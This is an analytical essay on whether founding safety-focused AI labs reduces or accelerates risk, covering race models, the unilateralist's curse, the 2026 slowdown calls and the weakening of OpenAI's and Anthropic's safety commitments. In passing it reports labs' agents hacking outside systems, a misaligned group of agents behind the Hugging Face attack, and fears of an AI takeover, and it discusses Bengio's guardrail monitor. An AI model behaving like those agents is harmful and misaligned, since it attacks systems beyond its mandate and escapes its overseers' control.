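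The order of events fits Amodei's story, though he said "within a few months" and DeepMind took eight. There is also some direct evidence of influence. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's policy, along with OpenAI's framework, guidance from the British government, and a post by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Those other citations suggest a different explanation, which is government pressure. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that its framework followed the approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's term. Britain had asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. DeepMind published its framework a week before the next summit, in Seoul, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*, and companies promised at that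 summit to publish such frameworks. Dubach argues more generally in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance. Such pressure probably explains much of the later adoption because it gave companies a reason to act quickly, though Anthropic had also given them a worked example.

Amodei credits METR and the researcher Paul Christiano with helping to develop the idea behind Anthropic's policy. An organization that builds no frontier models, such as METR, could help design the policy, but a lab had to be willing to try it first. Amodei says people at other companies used Anthropic's policy to argue for adopting their own.

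A published framework reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. Anthropic reports that its policy led it to build better classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests and answers, and that some other companies have since added similar filters against biological weapons. These changes are better evidence of reduced risk than the frameworks themselves, but the account comes from Anthropic, and the other companies might have added filters anyway.

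Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, complained that the company's founding essay never explained why other labs would pay attention to its safety work. Rivals' behavior suggests a partial answer. They copied a policy document, which was fairly easy and earned public credit, but not the six-month delay, which lost Anthropic customers. If that pattern holds, the race to the top will spread the easier precautions but not those that would make a company lose its position.

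Copying can also make AI less safe. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's weaker 2026 commitments as an excuse to weaken their own, though they welcome its new promise to match rivals' better safeguards where the cost is comparable. Amodei also wanted regulation, because a few companies that don't copy others' safeguards can still cause a disaster.

### A voice in policy

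A company that builds frontier models can tell governments what the models do, and officials may listen to it more than to an outside critic. Amodei warned the US Senate in 2023 that AI could pose serious biological risks within two to three years. He says that Anthropic was the only AI company to take a detailed positive view of SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft firmly opposed it. Later laws in California and New York include framework rules that resemble what companies had already written.

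But Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023 alongside two academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, neither of whom ran an AI company, so senators evidently did not require witnesses to have a frontier lab. A lab can add evidence from inside, but Anthropic's has been less persuasive than it hoped. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low. Longer laboratory studies have not shown that the risk is high, and newer models are released before the studies finish. Anthropic concedes that this ambiguity makes its public case weak.

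Commercial interest also weakens a lab's voice in policy debates. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, told his followers in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite, citing OpenAI's effort to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states. Williams and Freund make a milder criticism of Anthropic, arguing that if no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does. When the labs did ask for restraint that September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the United States could not pause because China wouldn't.

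### Gathering careful researchers

Much of the correspondence among OpenAI's founders was about hiring. OpenAI first offered its founding team $175,000 a year, then raised the offers by $100,000 the day after the launch, when DeepMind was reportedly preparing large counteroffers. One member, Wojciech Zaremba, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The lab's stated mission evidently let it hire people for far less than they could earn elsewhere.

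Amodei would rather have 100 very able people who share a mission than 1,000 people of whom only 200 fit that description, because people who trust one another need fewer rules and have fewer internal political battles. This could matter a lot for safety, since a company whose staff care about safety will find it harder to cut corners quietly.

If people leave a rival to join the new lab, though, the rival loses the staff most likely to object to a dangerous release. The new lab then looks safer by comparison partly because the rival has become less safe. The size of this effect depends on how much influence those people had at the rival, and Amodei's account of OpenAI suggests that his group felt they had too little.

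### Labs that stay away from products

Two people named in OpenAI's 2015 announcement later founded organisations meant to avoid its commercial pressures. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company said its first product would be a safe superintelligence. Having no earlier products frees it from release schedules and gives rivals little to copy. But it still planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead, and it raised billions of dollars from investors who presumably expect a return. In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he saw value in letting the public encounter powerful AI gradually, so he was no longer sure of the original plan.

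Bengio, listed as an adviser in 2015, launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. It is working on what he calls Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but not pursue goals of its own. One use would be as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's proposed action causes harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high.

LawZero can be useful without winning the AI race, and it is probably too small to intensify that race much. But it needs the companies building agents to adopt its guardrail, and it has no product or market position to help persuade them. Bengio has also said that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it watches. If he is right, LawZero will eventually need something close to a frontier model, or a partner that has one.

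### When founding a lab helps

A simple condition combines these mechanisms. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if a rival leads at the critical time, and *s* the chance if the new lab leads. Let *w* be the chance that the new lab does lead. Without it, the risk is *r*. With it, the risk is *s* in a share *w* of cases and *r* in the rest, so the average falls by *w*(*r* − *s*). Rivals that copy the new lab's good practice remove a further amount of risk, *b*, and the faster race caused by another competitor adds an amount, *d*. Founding the lab reduces the risk only if

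*w*(*r* − *s*) + *b* > *d*

If *w* = 0.25, *r* = 0.20, *s* = 0.10 and *b* = 0, the new lab halves the risk when it leads, but it leads only a quarter of the time. That lowers the risk by 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points, before counting the effect of a faster race. If the faster race adds more than 2.5 points of risk, founding the lab does harm. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of the five quantities well.

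Copying matters a great deal here because rivals lead in the other three-quarters of cases. If imitating the new lab cut their risk from 20% to 18%, *b* would be 0.75 × 0.02, or 1.5 points, and the total gain would rise to 4 points. Hiring away a rival's careful staff has the opposite effect. If it raised the rivals' risk from 20% to 22%, it would instead subtract 1.5 points, leaving a gain of only 1 point before counting any effect on the race. For an organisation like LawZero, which is not trying to lead, *w* is close to zero, so it reduces risk only if *b* exceeds *d*.

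Founders are poorly placed to estimate *s*, because hardly anyone starts a company believing it will be as careless as its rivals. If the new lab's risk were 15% instead of 10%, the gain in the first example would halve to 1.25 points.

A new lab also helps less if the government can stop dangerous models, because the risk would then be lower whichever lab led. With *r* at 0.05 and *s* at 0.04, the new lab would reduce the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, and the added risk from even a slightly faster race would outweigh that.

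## Does another safety-focused lab speed up the race?

Another safety-focused lab probably does speed up the race, which is the main harm to weigh against its benefits. There are two theoretical reasons to expect this harm, and the history of AI since 2015 gives a rough idea of its size.

### A race in which the fastest team wins

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The rules are simple:

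1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and a number µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Here *e* is the team's hostility to its rivals. At *e* = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

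µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any fully careful team, however skilled. If µ is 5, most gaps in skill are too wide to close by dropping precautions.

The authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing only its own. Take *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now riskier, which costs ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

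*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With µ = 2, *e* = 1 and three teams, *s* is two-thirds, so the race ends in disaster one time in three. A fourth team raises that to one in two. If all the teams had kept to full safety, each would have had the same chance of winning and no disaster would have followed, but each would then have had a reason to cheat.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

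| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more risk, but adding teams can reduce risk when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. If skill matters enough, the overall risk falls. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers it from 3% to about 1.3%.

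Less hostility always helps. With three ignorant teams and µ = 2, halving *e* cuts the risk from 33% to zero.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its own precautions. When teams know nobody's capability, including their own, the risk is never higher than when they know only their own or everyone's. Either of those two cases can be the riskier one. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's, because a leader that can see it is well ahead can be careful.

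### How well AI labs fit the model

AI labs trade safety for speed when they decide how long to test a model, but some safety work, such as training on human feedback, also helps sales.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that real teams were close to the ignorant case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be. Since then, labs have become able to compare models on public benchmarks, and some disclose more. For example, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss (a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training) after OpenAI had published its own. In the race model, such openness can raise the risk. But the model leaves out agreements between teams, and rivals can't agree on limits without measures they can all check. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes trust harder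 to build.

The race model's assumption that one winner ends the race doesn't fit the AI industry well. Several labs sell models of similar ability, and a lab in second place can also cause an accident, as the attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents showed. Each extra lab is therefore another possible source of accidents, which the race model leaves out.

The model's assumption that capability is fixed also fits real labs badly. Labs buy capability with money and staff, so a new lab can attract investors who would otherwise have stayed out of AI, and can push its rivals to spend more. This may be the main way a new lab speeds up the race, and the model leaves it out.

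The model also has no team that is careful on principle. A team that always chose full safety would win only when its lead in skill exceeded what its rivals gained by cutting corners. In a close race it would rarely win, so it would do little good or harm. A safety-focused lab that wants to lead has to give up some of that caution.

Founders who expect their rivals to be careless also have a reason to hurry, much as founders who hate their rivals do. If a team would build with 90% safety and expects its rival to manage 50%, winning raises the chance of a good outcome by 40 percentage points, even if the team doesn't care who gets the credit (*e* = 0). If both teams were 90% safe, a hostility of about 0.44 would give the same incentive to win.

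Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the halves could forget each other's capabilities. Anthropic's founders knew OpenAI's capabilities when they split from it, since several of them had worked on its largest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a careful rival and assist it is much closer to what Armstrong and colleagues recommend, but OpenAI has not acted on it.

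### The most optimistic founder decides

Too many labs can appear even without rivalry. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider people who all want what is best for everyone and differ only in their judgement.

Suppose that founding another lab would do harm, and that five groups could each found one. Each group studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 20% chance of wrongly concluding that a new lab would help. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8^5, or 33%, so the chance that at least one group founds a lab is 67%. With two groups it would be 36%, and with ten it would be 89%. In general, it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* for *N* groups that each err with probability *p*.

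The unilateralist's curse resembles the winner's curse in auctions. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that a winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else valued the item less. Similarly, when several people could each found a lab, the one with the highest estimate of its value is the one who acts. As the group grows, the average of many honest estimates tends to approach the truth, but the highest estimate tends to move further above it. A founder's sincerity is therefore poor evidence that founding was a good idea.

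Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone, and they suggest several ways of doing so:

- The groups can pool their information and reasons before anyone decides. This may resolve the disagreement, though people often still disagree after full discussion.
- Each group can discount its own estimate by asking what would be true if it were the most optimistic of all. In the authors' worked example, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate. One of two should wait until the estimate is about half a typical error above zero, and one of four until it is a full typical error above.
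- The groups can vote. With five groups and a 20% error rate, the chance that a majority errs is about 6%, compared with 67% when anyone may act alone.
- They can defer to an existing law or institution, even while disagreeing with it. The authors' slogan is "comply in action, defy in thought."

Deferring to institutions is little use to founders who expect those institutions to fail. A vote is feasible, and biologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended some genetic engineering research until they could discuss it together. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who judged a project harmful may have stopped developing the ability to carry it out, so a vote among those still able to act is biased towards going ahead. A meeting of AI lab leaders has this problem because it leaves out the researchers who refused to build frontier models.

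*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* also raises a historical objection to its own proposal. Much progress came from dissidents whom most of their contemporaries would have voted down, and Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had polled his colleagues. The paper replies that successful rebels may simply be easier to remember, and that older societies may have been so deferential that they benefited from some excess independence. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* treats this concession about dissidents as a serious weakness. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people may already conform enough instinctively to cancel the curse.

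Two better objections apply to AI labs. The curse assumes that an action is worth the same whoever takes it, but the case for a safety-focused lab is that it matters who builds AI. The curse also assumes independent judgements, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic came from overlapping circles and read the same arguments. If all five groups were always right or wrong together, the chance of a harmful founding would fall from 67% to 20%, but a vote among them would no longer catch the mistake.

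A founder who knows of several other capable people who considered starting a lab and declined should still want a clear expected benefit, not just a slight one, before going ahead.

### What happened after each new lab

Each lab founded out of distrust of the previous one eventually needed more money than donors would give. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and reportedly about $10 billion more in early 2023. Google and Amazon then invested billions in Anthropic. Some of this money would have gone into AI even if neither lab had existed, for example through Google's own research, but it is hard to believe all of it would have.

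Release dates are the clearest evidence of acceleration. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its rival, Bard, ten weeks later, and Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine the following day. On 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021 but kept it from most of the public. ChatGPT therefore seems to have sped up Google's release of a chatbot far more than it improved Google's ability to build one.

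OpenAI knew that this could happen. In the system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks, it said it had spent six months on safety work before the launch and had asked forecasters how the launch might speed up the race. The forecasters expected that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, but OpenAI launched the model in March.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. Automated tests may explain part of the change. According to Basu, a New York Times investigation later found that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

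Anthropic held back its first model, but by early 2025 it was hurrying to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet before competitors' models while closing a funding round that valued it at more than $60 billion. In its prospectus, which had leaked by September 2026, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu reports, and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

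None of this evidence isolates the effect of adding one more lab. Over the same years, computing power was getting cheaper and models were getting better, and any lab's success would have attracted investors. Bard's arrival ten weeks after ChatGPT is good evidence that one company's release can hurry another's, but the evidence that OpenAI's founding in 2015 brought powerful AI forward by years is much weaker.

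### Would others have done it anyway?

A new lab can speed up the race even if, as founders often argue, someone else would have built the same thing soon afterwards. LaMDA is evidence for their argument, since Google already had much of the technology. But if a lab shortens the wait for each of four successive generations of models by three months, the last one arrives a year early, and safety researchers have a year less to work.

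The argument that others would have gone ahead anyway is a better defense of one lab than of all of them. Each founder can truthfully make it, even though together the founders have sped up the whole field.

Amodei (2026) gives a fuller defence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on the race to the top. He says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies almost always became more interested in it. He also concedes the main objection, that his strategy works best for the leading company but "being ahead also accelerates the field."

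Amodei thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but he is judging his own company and doesn't estimate the acceleration to weigh against the benefits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Labs that held a model back

Labs have sometimes delayed releasing models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months because it feared misuse, and Anthropic also delayed releasing its first Claude model. Neither delay stopped rivals from developing their own models.

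A more recent delay was shorter. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI said it would slow the development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. It released Astra in early September. Days later, according to Axios, OpenAI revealed that a more powerful unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

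Holding back a release protects the public from misuse of that model. It doesn't necessarily slow the race, because the lab can keep using the model internally, including to help build the next one.

### The calls to slow down in September 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories, including Amodei and Pachocki, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry might have to pace development so that society had time to strengthen its defences (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

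On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons to slow down immediately. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the internet.

He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compared studying them to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He thought current models were far more informative, so an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk.

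His plan had three parts. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and those countries would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first part, which lets outsiders check whether a lab is slowing down but doesn't slow it.

Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Altman promised similar access for evaluators and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). Amodei thought some of the most useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

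Critics doubted the motive behind the plan. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said it would concentrate power in Anthropic. David Sacks set a reasonable test by daring the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, and said a refusal would show that the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

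The labs have passed only part of Sacks's test. Their leaders signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September, but OpenAI announced many new products the same day. Altman postponed the company's stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, according to Basu. Anthropic did start working with embedded evaluators. In November Amodei proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself and described voluntary steps towards it.

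Pachocki proposed in November that each lab adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss and not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out drawbacks. Pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so a lab could stay within a limit on loss and still build a much more capable model.

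A general slowdown faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because any one developer can spoil it by refusing to take part. If the slowdown would be good but each of five developers independently had a 20% chance of thinking otherwise, at least one would refuse 67% of the time. Refusal would be even more likely if a developer could profit by continuing while the others slowed down.

### How much time a lead can buy

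Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) gives one measure of that lead. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the general lag of open models at about four months. According to its figures, the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models, so the lag may be shrinking.

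Suppose the leaders are three months ahead and halve their speed while the follower keeps its pace. The follower gains half a month every month and catches up after six. The leaders have made three months' progress by then, so they are three months behind where they would have been. If they stop entirely, the follower catches up after three months, and the leaders have again lost three months. A gentler slowdown lasts longer but causes the same total delay by the time the follower catches up.

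Three months would be enough for a serious round of testing, since OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4. It is much less than the year or two that Amodei wants for alignment research.

The true figure could be larger, because leading labs have unreleased models that are ahead of their public ones, and because a follower that learns from the leader's products will slow down once there is nothing new to learn from. It could also be smaller, because the best Chinese model may not be available to download. A lab that slows down alone has even less time if another American lab is close behind it.

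Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing power from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for such research before the limit. A year is four times Raschka's lag, so the full delay probably depends on the followers slowing down too, or being further behind than benchmark scores suggest. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

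Governments can also lengthen the lead. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which would leave Chinese developers with less computing power. But stricter export controls might make Beijing less willing to agree to limits.

In the race model, when every team can see the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by its hostility to the runner-up, capped at full safety. Halving the hostility therefore raises safety as much as doubling the lead. The White House has taken a small step toward less hostility with a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

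## Do a private lab's safety promises survive competition?

As competition has grown, OpenAI and Anthropic have weakened or dropped several of their most demanding safety promises. They have kept many less demanding ones, and Anthropic has sometimes made sacrifices that no written promise required. The founders expected commercial pressure and set up legal structures and written policies to resist it.

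### How the founders tried to bind themselves

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders pressing for profit but also can't sell shares. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, kept it under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap would matter if OpenAI built AGI and became worth trillions, but it did little to reduce ordinary commercial pressure, because an investor hoping to triple their money wants revenue just as much with the cap as without it.

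The nonprofit's board was supposed to deal with ordinary pressure. Its directors owed their duty to the mission, most could not hold a stake in the company, and they could dismiss the chief executive.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This status protects directors who choose caution, since a shareholder would struggle to sue them for giving up profit. It does much less to restrain directors who choose profit, because in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue to enforce the balance, and they lose the most money from a delay.

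In September 2023, Anthropic announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, and Anthropic planned for that number to grow to a majority of the board. A director who votes for an expensive delay then answers partly to people who lose no money from it. Anthropic also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

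Safety frameworks govern a company's decisions rather than who makes them. The company decides which safeguards a dangerous capability would require before it has a finished model waiting for release. Anthropic called this an "internal forcing function", meaning staff would treat the safeguards as a condition of launching and would build them sooner.

### What happened when OpenAI's board used its power

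On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision, including Ilya Sutskever. The board had the legal authority to dismiss him, but within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging for employees to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion.

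The board controlled the company, but the staff could leave and Microsoft supplied the computing power. If the employees had left, the nonprofit would have controlled very little, and they would have continued the same work at a company with no charter to restrain it. A board in that position can dismiss a chief executive only if the staff or the main investor will accept it.

Altman's firing is an imperfect example of a conflict between safety and profit. The directors explained their decision badly, which made it easy for employees to side with Altman. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded that the directors acted because of a breakdown of trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the board's position would have been just as weak whatever its reasons.

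OpenAI broke another promise more quietly. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI smarter than people. The team's leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. People familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received close to that share.

### The restructuring and Musk's lawsuit

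In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a revised restructuring that October.

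The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new corporation and Microsoft about 27%. The cap on returns disappeared. The Foundation still appoints the corporation's directors, and its safety committee can stop a release, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the new structure began. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the Foundation's control as formal and OpenAI as, in practice, a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder.

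The nonprofit probably kept control because two public officials could have challenged the deal, so the survival of this part of the private promise depended on government oversight.

Elon Musk's attempt to enforce the original promise in court failed. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to hand up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, Altman and Greg Brockman to be dismissed, and the for-profit company to be dismantled (Ruwitch, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that he had sued too late. The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

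Musk has said he will appeal. Even if he wins, his case is a poor model for enforcing such promises. Very few people can claim that a nonprofit personally wronged them by changing course, and Musk owned a rival lab that would have gained from OpenAI's dismantling.

### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best-documented safety promise in the industry, because the company publishes old versions and a changelog. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions in less than three years.

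| Version | Date | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and a pause in training if the safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three, fewer fixed tests, a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds, but no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
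| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard stops covering theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; regular risk reports and public goals instead |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | More power for the Trust over outside reviews, and a reworked threshold for automated AI research |

Anthropic originally said its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards could not keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise lasted through several revisions. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

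Anthropic had already loosened smaller requirements. In October 2024 it listed four places where it had fallen short of the first version of its safety policy. One set of evaluations finished three days late, some lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, one used different tasks from those specified, and one did not establish the required safety margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems plausible, and few companies publish such a list. But it responded to two of them by relaxing the rule. It doubled the time between evaluations, and it dropped the fixed margin because, it said, nobody could yet estimate such margins with confidence.

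The May 2025 change is harder to judge. That month, Anthropic first activated its stricter safeguards and revised its safety policy so that the accompanying security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company argued that it was mainly worried about large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that an employee stealing the model would hardly affect that risk. The argument is reasonable, but an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have made it if the original standard had been easy to meet.

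### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: the tests were ambiguous, the political climate was against regulation, and no company could meet the top-level requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a study by the research organisation RAND, according to which security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. A statement to Business Insider, reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, gave "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as reasons.

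OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Version 3.4, still current in December 2026, keeps a conditional promise to delay. It applies only to "highly capable" models, those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or could plausibly explain a doubling in the speed of AI progress. The July revision added that steady progress would not count, even if AI tools were the only thing keeping it steady. For models above that line, the promise depends on Anthropic's rivals:

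- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, it will try to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

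Anthropic's commitment to pause does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is the situation the founders feared. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it has not promised to.

The Trust gained some power in the rewrite. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report. The Trust can also demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers. However, the board need only consult the Trust before changing any part of the policy, including the rule that requires the Trust's approval. The trustees have more influence through their power to elect directors.

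California can fine a developer for breaking its own published framework, but this has had less effect on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy than one might expect, because Anthropic meets the law's requirements through a separate compliance framework. Breaking the policy alone would therefore probably damage only the company's reputation. The fine also gives every developer a reason to make only modest promises in the framework that the law enforces.

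### Honest learning or a broken promise?

People who write a policy for technology that doesn't exist yet will get things wrong, and it would be silly to keep a mistaken rule just to look consistent. The first version of Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive without help, but Anthropic later decided that this ability, at the level it had specified, did not justify those safeguards. Some revisions made the policy stricter, for example by adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and giving the Trust power over reviewers.

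This defence works less well for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic learned that its thresholds were hard to measure, but it did not learn that the danger was smaller. Competition and politics made the promise harder to keep, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is hard.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, argues that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that the policy was binding. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter replied that Anthropic staff had said more than a dozen times that it was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think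 it broke its commitments. Both sides can be right, since the text allowed revision while staff apparently promised more than the text did. People who joined the company or held back criticism because of what staff told them have a fair complaint.

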